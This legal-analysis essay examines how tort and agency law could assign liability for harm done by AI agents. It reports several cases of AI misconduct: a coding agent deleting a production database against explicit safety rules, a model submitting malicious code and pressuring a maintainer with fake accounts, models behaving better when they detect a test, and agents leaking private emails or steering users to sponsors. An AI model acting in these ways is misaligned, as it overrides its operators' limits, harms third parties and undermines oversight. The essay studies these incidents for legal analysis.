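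An employee's skill and discretion do not normally release the employer from liability. In the early twentieth century, however, English and American hospitals often escaped liability for their doctors and nurses, on the ground that no manager could tell a surgeon how to operate. New York's courts tried to distinguish a nurse's "medical" mistakes, for which the hospital was not liable, from "administrative" ones, for which it was. The Court of Appeal in London moved away from the exemption in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), where a patient treated for two stiff fingers was left with a useless hand. New York's highest court did the same in *Bing v. Thunig* (1957). In a 2012 UK Supreme Court case about abuse by members of a Catholic teaching order, Lord Phillips said that control now means directing what an employee does rather than how, since many employees have expertise that nobody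 else in the company could direct.

This history matters for AI agents because courts have already tried releasing employers from liability when their workers acted autonomously. They abandoned that approach, partly because hospitals had come to operate like other businesses and could insure themselves in the same way.

The employee is also liable. The victim can sue either the employee or the employer, and an employer that pays can in principle recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer compensated the father and then recovered the money from the son. British insurers later agreed to stop bringing such claims, and employers rarely bring them, but an employee who might be sued or sacked has a reason to take care.

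Gabison and Xian distinguish vicarious liability from claims for the employer's own negligent hiring or supervision, which can succeed where vicarious liability fails. If a building company gives a guard a master key without checking his record and he robs a tenant, the robbery may well be a frolic, outside the scope of his employment, but the company was still careless in giving him the key.

### Treating software as an employee

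Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues most directly for extending the rule. Because victims cannot collect from an AI system, Lior would make whoever controls it pay for the damage it does, without proof of fault. Lior calls that person the principal, the usual legal term for someone an agent acts for.

On this account, an AI system cannot go on a frolic. A human employee has a life and motives outside work, but software is working for somebody whenever it is running, so the principal is liable for everything it does. Lior expects the typical problem to be excessive loyalty, when an agent goes to bizarre lengths to finish what it was told to do.

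Identifying the principal is harder. Lior considers choosing whoever sent the system on its task, which is roughly the approach of Israel's agency statute, but prefers whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide it, which is closer to American law. Early in a technology's life this will often be the designer or trainer, and later the owner or operator. If several people qualify, the victim can recover full damages from any of them. Lior rejects naming the liable party in advance by statute because control varies so much from case to case. Firms might therefore learn that they were the principal only after an accident, when it is too late to insure against it.

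Lior's own example shows how unclear the test is. A security robot ran over a toddler at a shopping centre. Assuming that the centre owned the robot and chose its patrol route, Lior names the centre as principal, but adds the designer if the designer already knew of the malfunction and had not updated the software. Leaving a known danger unrepaired is negligence, so fault helps to decide who bears a liability that is not supposed to depend on fault.

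In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes that the law treat an algorithm as a company's employee if the company has substantial control over it and takes substantial benefit from it. The company would then be liable for the algorithm as it would be for a human employee. Diamantis worries that companies could otherwise avoid liability by automating. A bank is liable if its loan officer discriminates, and it should not be better off for having replaced the officer with software. The benefit requirement helps to separate a firm that runs an agent for profit from one that only had some influence on how it works, although an AI developer that charges for every use also benefits.

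Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, is more cautious and uses agency law to clarify the problems without applying it directly. The Restatement of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and says they cannot be agents in the legal sense. Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies this position with the words "at present" and cites only one article in support, but still reports an apparent consensus that the position is right.

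Kolt also warns that if liability depends on how much control a principal exercises, an operator can reduce its liability by controlling its AI less. The hospital cases suggest that courts can avoid this problem, since judges stopped asking whether the hospital could direct the surgeon's hands. Kolt would instead look at how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources it has to remedy the damage. Relevant evidence would include who had seen the safety test results and who could change the agent's design.

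Kolt finds the employer's own negligence the more useful model. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Kolt is less sure about copying two other features of agency law. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm may let too many firms escape it when the agents are hard to predict. Holding agents with special skills to a higher standard of care could lead the best-resourced developers to avoid building, say, a specialised medical agent and leave that work to weaker companies.

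### Sorting by what the person and the agent were doing

Yao (2026) thinks in *Acting with AI* that no single analogy is enough, because people use the same agent in different ways. Yao classifies the step that caused the harm by how it related to the person's plan, and matches each class to a rule about humans.

| What was happening | Example | Human counterpart | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|---|
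| Tool use: the person controls each step | Looking something up with a search engine | Using an ordinary product | The maker, if the tool or its warnings were defective |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Booking a flight | Client and independent contractor | The developer or deployer that left the agent's powers too wide |
| Joint planning: the person follows the agent's advice | A lawyer files a brief using cases the AI supplied | A professional relying on a consultant | Either or both, depending on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty |
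| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot moves towards encouraging self-harm | An employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

Courts would sort cases by reading the agent's log, the timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. They would ask whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation. An act is high-risk if, for example, it is irreversible or affects third parties. If a chain connects the goal to the act, the case is one of joint planning, even if nobody authorised the act; otherwise, the agent was drifting.

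In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats this as joint planning because buying a sponsorship is a way of getting into Davos. Heyneman had chosen the goal and left the means to the agent, like someone hiring a contractor. Yao would hold mainly responsible whoever let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a requirement to ask for approval.

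The contractor comparison seems doubtful. It assumes that someone who specifies only the goal is not an employer, an idea that Lord Phillips and the hospital cases abandoned. A user who can interrupt an agent and change its permissions also has more of a right to control it than most people have over their plumber. And a human contractor is a separate business that can pay for its own mistakes. Because an agent can't, Yao has to substitute the developer, on the theory that the developer equipped the contractor with dangerous tools, which is really a complaint about design.

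When a human employee goes on a frolic, the employer is released and the employee pays. When an agent drifts, Yao releases the user, and the developer pays under product liability. Here too, employment law explains why the user escapes liability but not why the developer should be liable. Lior would hold the user or deployer liable because, on Lior's account, software never goes on a frolic.

Yao's classification is still useful for organising evidence. It makes courts look at a particular step rather than argue about whether an agent is "autonomous" in general. The party most likely to be sued often controls the log, and Yao would let courts draw conclusions against that party if the log is missing or incomplete. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against actual court decisions.

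### Gaps in scope

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of vicarious liability for AI, much of it about harm that the doctrine would miss. Suppose an agent shopping online for party supplies defrauds a stranger for no reason connected with the party. Treating the fraud as part of the agent's employment would stretch the idea a long way. The problem is worse when developers publish a model for anyone to download. Once the model runs on someone else's computer, it no longer acts for the developer, just as a man who got his job training from a charity does not act for the charity when he later commits a wrong at work.

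Lior answers the party example by saying that the agent had no private purpose to pursue. *Bushey* may offer a better answer. If agents are known to behave strangely, then strange behaviour is a risk of using them, just as drunken sailors are a risk of running ships. That is a good reason to make the deployer pay, but it doesn't extend to the developer of a downloadable model, who is not running anything.

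Ramakrishnan also objects that courts applying the doctrine examine the wrong conduct. If a model makes up an answer and tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible, a court might call the model negligent. If the model instead got the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, the court would have to consider whether the model should have trusted the developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer might escape liability on that ground, since it supplied the bad information. In another example, a user shows signs of being suicidal while talking to a company's chatbot, and a week later a different chatbot from the same company tells her where the tall buildings are. The second chatbot was not careless, because it had no information about those signs, but the company could have passed the warning on.

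Courts could apply vicarious liability to developers and keep ordinary negligence as well. A hospital, for example, is liable both for its surgeons' mistakes and for running a bad record system. Ramakrishnan accepts that the two kinds of liability could coexist but thinks the combination would distort safety work. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests rather than check users' identities, even if the identity checks worked better, because vicarious liability depends on how the model behaves. The distortion is real but probably modest. A shop has a similar reason to train its cashiers instead of buying a safe, but the risk of a negligence claim over the missing safe gives it a reason to buy one.

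### When software counts as careless

Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee. Ramakrishnan does not think this is a problem for AI agents when the wrong is intentional, because an agent that hires a hitman is pursuing a goal in whatever sense the law requires. Carelessness is harder to show, because a person who weighs a risk badly has been careless, but a model may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could criticise.

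Diamantis and others have proposed getting around this by comparing error rates. A diagnostic system would be negligent if it made more mistakes than competent doctors do. Ramakrishnan sees two difficulties. First, if most competent doctors come to rely on the same system, its error rate and theirs become the same, and it can never be negligent. Second, general-purpose agents do many things that no group of humans does in a comparable way. If a household assistant that runs a whole home malfunctions and burns it down, it is unclear whose fire record a court should compare with the assistant's. Comparing the assistant with other AI agents raises more questions, such as whether to compare the models alone or include the software built around them.

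The best reply is that courts rarely use statistics to decide whether a person was careless. They ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the defendant did, and they ignore most facts about the defendant's mind, as they did with Vince, who set himself and his nephew alight during a psychotic episode. A court can ask the same question about an AI agent's action. Common practice doesn't settle the matter either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although most tugs then had none either.

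This reply works well where a human could have done the same job, such as writing an email or managing a database. It works poorly for the household assistant, and it will work less well in general as agents take on jobs at a speed and scale no human could manage.

### A gap in negligence that vicarious liability could fill

Ramakrishnan prefers vicarious liability on one point, because negligence law protects people much less well against financial loss, emotional distress or loss of liberty than against injury and property damage. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online shop profitable. A person who did the same would have committed a wrong, but the developer was only careless, and the law imposes no general duty to avoid carelessly causing strangers financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader whose parrot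 escapes and says plausible things about the market. If a listener buys shares relying on what it said and loses money, the trader owes the listener nothing.

Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". Other examples include a chatbot that sexually traumatises a child without physically injuring anyone, and a shop's security agent that locks in an innocent customer. Treating the model's behaviour as a wrong and holding the developer liable for it would provide a remedy in many such cases.

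Extending employers' liability to AI agents would not fill the whole gap in liability. A testing firm may have grossly failed to check whether the model was prone to fraud, or a cloud company may have kept supplying computing power despite strong evidence of what the model was doing, and neither is plausibly the model's employer. But employers' liability has never reached everyone who contributed to an employee's wrong. A victim who can collect from the developer is much better off than one who can collect from nobody, and the law could deal with testers and cloud companies separately.

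### More than one master

Employment law is usually built around one employer and one employee. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that AI agents do not fit this pattern, because the companies that build them keep a persistent, extensive and largely hidden influence over what they do, even though the agents are supposed to act for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, used the phrase "shadow principals" a few months earlier and applied it to platforms and advertisers as well. They have in mind cases such as a shopping agent that steers its user towards a developer's commercial partner.

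Lee concludes that agency law needs adapting, and it has more precedents to draw on than the usual picture suggests. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver. The hirer told the driver which cargo to move but had no say in how he worked the controls. When the driver carelessly injured someone, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate working under two firms' supervision broke a sprinkler and flooded a factory, and the Court of Appeal held both firms liable in equal shares. American franchise law applies a similar test. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc.* (2004), Wisconsin's Supreme Court said that a franchisor is liable for its franchisee's conduct only if the franchisor controlled the specific part of the business that caused the harm.

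These cases would let a court divide liability between a developer that shaped how an agent works and a deployer that decided what it should work on. They do not solve the problem of secrecy. The Liverpool crane driver's employer was known, but a user cannot see what a developer trained an agent to prefer.

### Agents that cannot owe duties

A human agent owes the principal loyalty, honest disclosure, care and obedience. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents can meet none of these duties. They cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another study they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing details such as bank accounts and medical records after someone other than their owner said the request was urgent. The usual penalties for betraying a client don't work on an AI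 agent either, because it has no money, reputation or liberty to lose. Cheong and colleagues conclude that *respondeat superior* does not fit AI.

The failures are good evidence that users should not trust an AI agent as they would trust a lawyer. They are weaker evidence against vicarious liability, because an agent's duties to its principal are separate from the principal's duties to outsiders. A company is liable when its driver runs someone over on a delivery, even if the driver is disloyal, dishonest and penniless. One reason for the rule is that the driver may be unable to pay the victim's damages.

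When an AI agent replaces a human employee, there is no second defendant, so the firm bears all the liability. An employee who shares liability has a reason to be careful, and the employer can, at least in theory, recover damages from them. Lior accepts that the firm's liability for an AI agent is not really vicarious. This can matter because an insurance policy may cover vicarious liability and exclude other kinds.

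Another reply is to treat the company that provides the AI agent as the legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that when a customer uses software to make purchases, the customer could be the principal and the software's provider the agent. A company can owe duties and pay damages, and one American court has let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, which makes hiring software, was an agent of the employers using it. But agency requires the consent of both sides, and software companies have little reason to owe millions of customers the duties a lawyer owes a client.

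### Judging the firm instead

The rival view is that courts should disregard the agent's supposed wrong and ask whether the people behind it took care or sold a defective product. Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), defends existing tort law along these lines, and a statement on English law likewise rejects vicarious liability for AI. This approach is simpler because, to hold a developer liable, a court can look at the developer's own testing, training and monitoring without first treating the model as an employee.

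Ramakrishnan supports it too, but thinks that negligence law needs two repairs. The first would close the black hole by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. The strongest argument for this duty is that a developer makes the agent, including its tendencies, whereas an employer only hires someone. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) is a partial precedent. In that case, New York's highest court let an investor sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded the investor. The loss was purely financial, but the court thought that the bank knew or should have known about the risk from the employee's past behaviour.

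The second repair concerns proof. Outsiders know little about how a developer trained its model, and many of the experts who could explain it have worked for the large AI companies or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, modelled on a rule for ordinary products. If a kettle explodes on first use, many American courts let a jury infer, without expert evidence, that it was defective. Similarly, a victim who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without proving what the developer did wrong. A malfunction might mean behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a human or that violates a clear safety expectation. The developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

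Vicarious liability and negligence differ most when everybody was careful but the agent still did something that would have been careless in a human. Vicarious liability makes the deployer or another principal pay. Under negligence, the victim bears the loss unless the jury treats the malfunction as evidence that somebody was careless. Ramakrishnan's doctrine makes juries more likely to draw that inference, but only against developers, and a jury that believed the developer had taken care should still find for the developer.

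### The PocketOS deletion under each view

If a human engineer at PocketOS had used a token from an unrelated file to wipe a live database during a routine task, as the agent did, a court would not need error rates to find the engineer careless. The engineer would have been trying to do the job, so the deletion would not count as a frolic. PocketOS's written safety rules would not protect it from liability, just as printed instructions did not protect the omnibus company. If the law treated the agent as an employee, PocketOS would therefore be liable for the deletion.

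It is less clear that anyone could benefit from this. The rental firms already had contracts with PocketOS. Their customers had mostly lost time and money, and an engineer who carelessly causes strangers that kind of loss often commits no tort. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable only for a wrong the employee committed, so those customers would have no better claim than if a human engineer had carelessly deleted the data. The result might change if a court treated the deleted data as damaged property.

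To recover its own costs through vicarious liability, PocketOS would have to argue that Anysphere or Anthropic was the agent's real employer, or one of two employers, because an employer cannot sue itself. The crane case gives some support to this argument, since PocketOS chose the agent's task but those companies determined how the agent carried it out. They would answer that PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it.

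Yao's scheme would probably classify the deletion as joint planning, provided the log showed that the agent deleted the volume to get on with its task. The deletion was irreversible and affected third parties, and nobody confirmed it. Attention would then shift to Anysphere and Railway, which could have required confirmation, with any liability reduced for PocketOS's own carelessness.

A court that judged each firm's own conduct would consider many of the same facts more simply. It would ask whether PocketOS should have kept a recent backup elsewhere, whether Railway should have delayed deletions sent by programs, and whether Cursor's guardrails worked as advertised. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help PocketOS considerably, since an agent that breaks explicit safety rules and destroys a customer's data has violated a clear expectation. The wider duty of care would help less, because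 the deletion looks more like a blunder than a crime. Using a stray credential resembles hacking, but the token belonged to PocketOS and the agent was working for PocketOS.

The views would differ more if agents became much more reliable. If coding agents went years without an accident like this one, and sensible firms stopped restricting them so tightly, a deployer in PocketOS's position could argue that it had taken reasonable care, just as the parents of a well-behaved 13-year-old can. That would be a good defence under negligence but irrelevant under vicarious liability, as it was for the hospitals that employed excellent surgeons.

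## Whether greater capability makes an agent more culpable

In Germany and Japan, children gradually take over responsibility that their parents used to bear. AI agents are also becoming more able, so the comparison with children suggests that responsibility should pass to them too. Set out in premises, the argument goes like this:

1. How responsible an actor is depends on its capacity, meaning its understanding and self-control.
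2. Capability, meaning performance on tasks, is evidence of capacity.
3. AI agents are gaining capability.
4. Responsibility should therefore move from the people behind the agents to the agents themselves.

Agents are certainly gaining capability, but the rest of the argument is much weaker. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

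### Capacity as a threshold

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to show the different meanings of "responsible". As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors judged him sane and so responsible for his actions, and the courts held him legally responsible for the deaths. The doctors' finding concerned what Hart called capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand what the rules require, reason about it and act on the resulting decision.

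An AI agent can cause a loss, and a deployer can give it a job much like the captain's. But the argument above also depends on the claim that agents are acquiring what the doctors found in the captain.

Hart held that punishment should fall only on people who had normal capacities and a fair opportunity to use them. On this view, capacity is a condition for blame, but having more of it does not make someone more blameworthy. A brilliant surgeon who operates carefully and loses the patient is not at fault, while a mediocre surgeon who leaves a swab inside the patient is. Exceptional skill can raise the standard of care, so a specialist may be careless in missing something that a family doctor could reasonably miss. But the specialist is at fault only if they fall short of that standard, which skilled people usually do less often.

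Failing to use a capacity may not be enough for blame. Greenberg argues in *What does it say about me* that Hart never explains why such a failure reflects badly on the person. Many people would hesitate to blame a nurse who misreads a label at the end of a double shift, even though she could have read it correctly. The agent at PocketOS could list the safety rules it had broken, so it had presumably been able to process them. That ability alone would not make it culpable, even if it were the kind of thing that could be culpable.

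Hart thought the capacity requirement protected freedom, because people who can understand and obey the law can plan their lives to avoid punishment. This reason also applies poorly to AI agents, because they have no lives of their own to plan.

### Uneven abilities

Human abilities tend to develop together, so a person's performance on tasks is fairly good evidence of their capacity. Early intelligence testers relied on this when they assigned a child a "mental age", the age at which a typical child could pass the same tasks. A judge who learns that a girl can follow a recipe, manage her pocket money and travel across town alone has some reason to think she also knows not to throw stones at cars.

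AI models do not develop in that order. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In Anthropic's comparison, the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Almost no adult could match the first result, but a competent freelancer would do much better than the second, so no single mental age describes the model's performance on both.

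Neither score measures whether a model understands other people's interests or can hold back, which a court would want to know. Averaging a model's results across more benchmarks would not help, because most benchmarks test whether it can finish a task, and legal questions often depend on whether it would refrain from doing so.

### Whether agents respond to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a more useful test in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their view, someone is responsible for an action if the process that produced it was their own and responded to reasons. This requires the person to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in an intelligible pattern and to be able to act on them.

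Fischer and Ravizza require much less of the ability to act on reasons. A person meets their requirement if, in some possible situation, the same process would have led the person to act on a good reason to do otherwise. A thief who ignores his victim's distress but would stop for a large enough reward can still control his stealing.

Evidence about how AI agents fare on this test comes from an accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted. With the usual cyber safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real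 people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As the evidence increased, the model answered direct questions more accurately, usually replying that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it went back to the task with the same evidence, it attacked as often as before. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, although the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

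The model's answers show some recognition of moral reasons, and it usually complied with the ban, which could support the claim that it passes Fischer and Ravizza's test. But the test concerns the process that actually produced the action, and answering a question may involve a different process from working through a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long tasks. If so, its good answers are weak evidence of its capacity while it is working. Courts can infer a good deal from an interview with a human defendant because they assume that the defendant had the same understanding during the act.

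The model also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated, and the researchers found no clearly invalid reasons for the opposite conclusion. They describe this as a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task, though they didn't have the training details needed to establish the cause. A person who talks himself into believing that a victim isn't real may deserve more blame, because he had a motive for avoiding the truth. In a model, the same pattern may mainly reflect what its developer rewarded.

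The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8%; Mythos 5: 60% | Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, while OpenAI's attacked more with each release. Greater capability therefore does not necessarily bring restraint, and it can make attacks more common. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short, their recorded reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than the harm, and a more capable model can overcome more obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its reasoning treated the results it was getting as fabricated.

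Anthropic's improvement is also uncertain. References to a possible alignment test appeared much more often in the newer models' reasoning, so the models may have behaved well because of the test. When a defendant pleads an irresistible impulse, criminal lawyers have long asked whether he would have done it with a policeman at his elbow. If not, he could control himself. By that reasoning, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test has more self-control than one that attacks regardless. It is also harder to trust, so evidence that a model can control itself is not necessarily evidence that it is safe.

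Fischer and Ravizza's other requirement, that the process be the person's own, is harder to apply. They think people meet it partly by coming to see themselves, as they grow up, as fair targets of praise and blame. Developers reward and penalise models in training, but it is not obvious that a model that has adjusted to them has accepted responsibility for anything.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which gave the problem its name, argues that when an agent is not culpable, there may be nobody else to blame. Matthias holds that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may come to act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict. Blaming them would then be unfair, and the machine can't take the blame either. He concludes that society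 must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He concluded that using them would be unethical, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

The gap also arises in law. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) gives the example of a software agent that causes a breach of contract. Under German law, the software has no legal capacity to act, so it cannot be liable. If its operator can show that they violated no duty of their own, the other party to the contract bears the loss.

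One reply to Matthias is that people can be at fault for releasing something they know they cannot predict. Erma Veith could not foresee that she would accelerate into a truck because she believed she could fly, but she had enough warning to know she should not drive. A firm that gives an unpredictable agent access to its customers' data is in a similar position. This reply covers many cases, but not those in which the risk was small, the benefits were large and everyone took sensible precautions. Nobody is culpable in those cases, just as nobody is culpable for many accidents with ladders and horses.

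Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), questions how independently the machines act. Self-driving cars and military robots pursue goals that people set, and people can monitor, stop or update them. Nyholm compares this to a collaboration in which the human is the senior partner and is responsible for what the partnership does. The comparison fits less well as people monitor the machines less, but the senior partner usually made that decision.

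Matthias's conclusion concerns blame, but victims can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. Employers and French parents pay compensation without having done anything wrong. John Danaher accepts in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that the law can arrange compensation, but points out that people who have suffered serious harm often want to see a culprit punished. If there is no culprit, they may seek to punish somebody who doesn't deserve it, such as a junior employee who was meant to be watching a screen.

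Another way to close the gap would be to declare the agent itself responsible. Waltermann argues that law is a human construction and can hold anything responsible that lawmakers choose. Waltermann therefore rejects the usual objection that AI systems lack something responsibility requires, such as consciousness or free will, and argues that there is no "real" agency, even in humans, that the law ought to copy. Holding an AI system responsible would not have to let people escape responsibility, because the law could hold both responsible.

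Waltermann's argument answers people who say that the law could never hold an AI agent responsible, but it also undermines the case for shifting responsibility to agents as they become more capable. If legal responsibility need not match any natural fact about an agent, lawmakers need not change it because agents can do more. They would have to ask what the change would achieve, and victims would gain nothing from it unless it also gave the agent legal personhood and money of its own.

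The argument from capability has a further problem. Even if an agent were fully culpable, others could still be liable, just as a careless delivery driver's own liability does not release the employer.

### An agent's behaviour as evidence about people

Several legal writers think courts should give great weight to an agent's behaviour without blaming the agent for it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. If AI programs have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by using a program in place of a person.

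They propose that courts use objective standards, such as the reasonable-person test in negligence. Courts could also treat a program as intending the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Under both approaches, the duty falls on the people who design, train, host or use the program, and they should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI. For instance, a company that uses software to manage clients' money should owe the same high standard of loyalty and care that a human manager would.

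In some areas, Ayres and Balkin would make the law stricter for AI than for people. An American politician who sues a journalist for defamation must show that the journalist knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Some victims lose under this rule, which is meant to keep people from being afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin argue that a chatbot has no freedom of speech to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They conclude that a developer should be liable if it was merely careless in designing a model that invents crimes and attributes them to a politician. A critic could reply that fear of liability may lead the developer to block accurate answers about politicians as well.

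Ayres and Balkin let a model's capability affect how much care its user owes. Someone who publishes a chatbot's answer now has a duty to check it, because chatbots are widely known to make things up. If some models became accurate enough that errors were rare, users could reasonably rely on them. The user's duty would then shrink, as a parent's does when a child matures, but it would not pass to the model.

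Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to attribute an agent's conduct to people, but they object to the claim that AI has no intentions. In their view, intent in law has never described a person's actual state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour would have led a reasonable person to take him seriously. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that a court could treat an agent's act as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

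The law firm Jones Walker summarises a framework that separates three questions. Status is whether something is a legal person. Attribution is how the law assigns intent and responsibility for an act. Governance covers the liability rules, regulation and insurance that put this into practice. An AI agent could lack legal personhood and its acts could still have legal consequences for its developer or deployer.

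Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin's work as an example of "metaphysical denial", which overstates the disagreement between the two pairs. Both would let courts ascribe intent to software when a rule requires it, and both would hold people responsible for the result. Ascribing intent could fill the gap that Ramakrishnan identified in negligence law for strangers whom an agent defrauds.

It could also leave victims worse off. Many liability insurance policies exclude deliberate harm. The nephew Vince set on fire could collect from Vince's insurer only because the judges thought Vince's illness made the injury accidental. If a court found that an agent intended the damage and attributed that intent to its deployer, the deployer's insurer might refuse to pay. A court could avoid this by limiting the finding to the victim's claim, the kind of purpose-by-purpose treatment that Gervais and Nay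 recommend.

### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to use an agent's traits as evidence. It describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software, and both the user and the developer escape liability because the agent acted independently. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction and couldn't supervise what followed, and the developer can say that its product has many legitimate uses.

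To get past this, Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine three features of the agent:

- its pursuit of goals, as a stand-in for human intent
- its ability to predict consequences, as a stand-in for human foresight
- its safety design, as a stand-in for the care that people took

The court would then map the causal links between the agents and the people involved, and divide culpability among the developer, anyone who later adapted the model, the deployer and the user.

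In the PocketOS case, this would mean asking how the agent searched for a way around the credential mismatch, whether it could have predicted what the deletion would do, and why nothing enforced the written safety rules by blocking the command. The last question is the most useful, because people design safety features and their choices leave records.

The other two features are riskier as evidence. A model may be able to predict that deleting a volume will destroy a customer's data even if nobody at the developer foresaw that the model would delete one. A court that inferred the developer's foresight from the model's ability to predict would make developers look more culpable as their models improved, however careful they had been. A developer's test results are better evidence of what its staff knew.

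A companion article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), is less hopeful about tracing fault. It argues that human and machine contributions can become so entangled that nobody can separate them. For accidents, it suggests replacing arguments about who caused what with strict liability for the enterprise or no-fault compensation schemes for particular industries. It treats evidence about an agent's traits as the more conservative option. Such evidence would probably work best where good logs exist, and a victim without access to the logs would be better off under strict liability.

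### Animals and their keepers

Animal law has long dealt with harm caused by something that acts on its own but cannot be at fault. The victim sues the owner or keeper, since the animal is property. A sheepdog is much more intelligent than a tortoise, but nobody thinks this makes the dog responsible for biting someone. Liability at common law depends heavily on how dangerous the animal is and what the keeper knew, unlike liability under the German rule for pets.

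Under the traditional scienter rule (from the Latin for "knowingly"), the keeper of a domestic animal is strictly liable for harm caused by a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind, if the keeper knew or had reason to know of that tendency. A dog that lunges at visitors gives its owner enough warning even if it has never bitten anyone, so the saying that every dog gets one free bite is misleading. If the keeper had no such warning, the victim normally has to prove negligence, although many American states now have statutes that make dog owners liable for bites regardless.

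The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable from the start. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was about as tame as a cow, but the circus still had to pay because the law classes elephants as a dangerous species, regardless of how gentle a particular elephant is.

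Both rules reverse the argument from capability, because the greater danger posed by a more capable agent would increase its keeper's liability without making the agent itself answerable. Lawmakers adapting these rules would have to choose between them. They could treat whole classes of agent as the law treats elephants, for instance any agent able to move money or delete data without approval. Or they could follow the scienter rule and make liability depend on what was known about the particular model.

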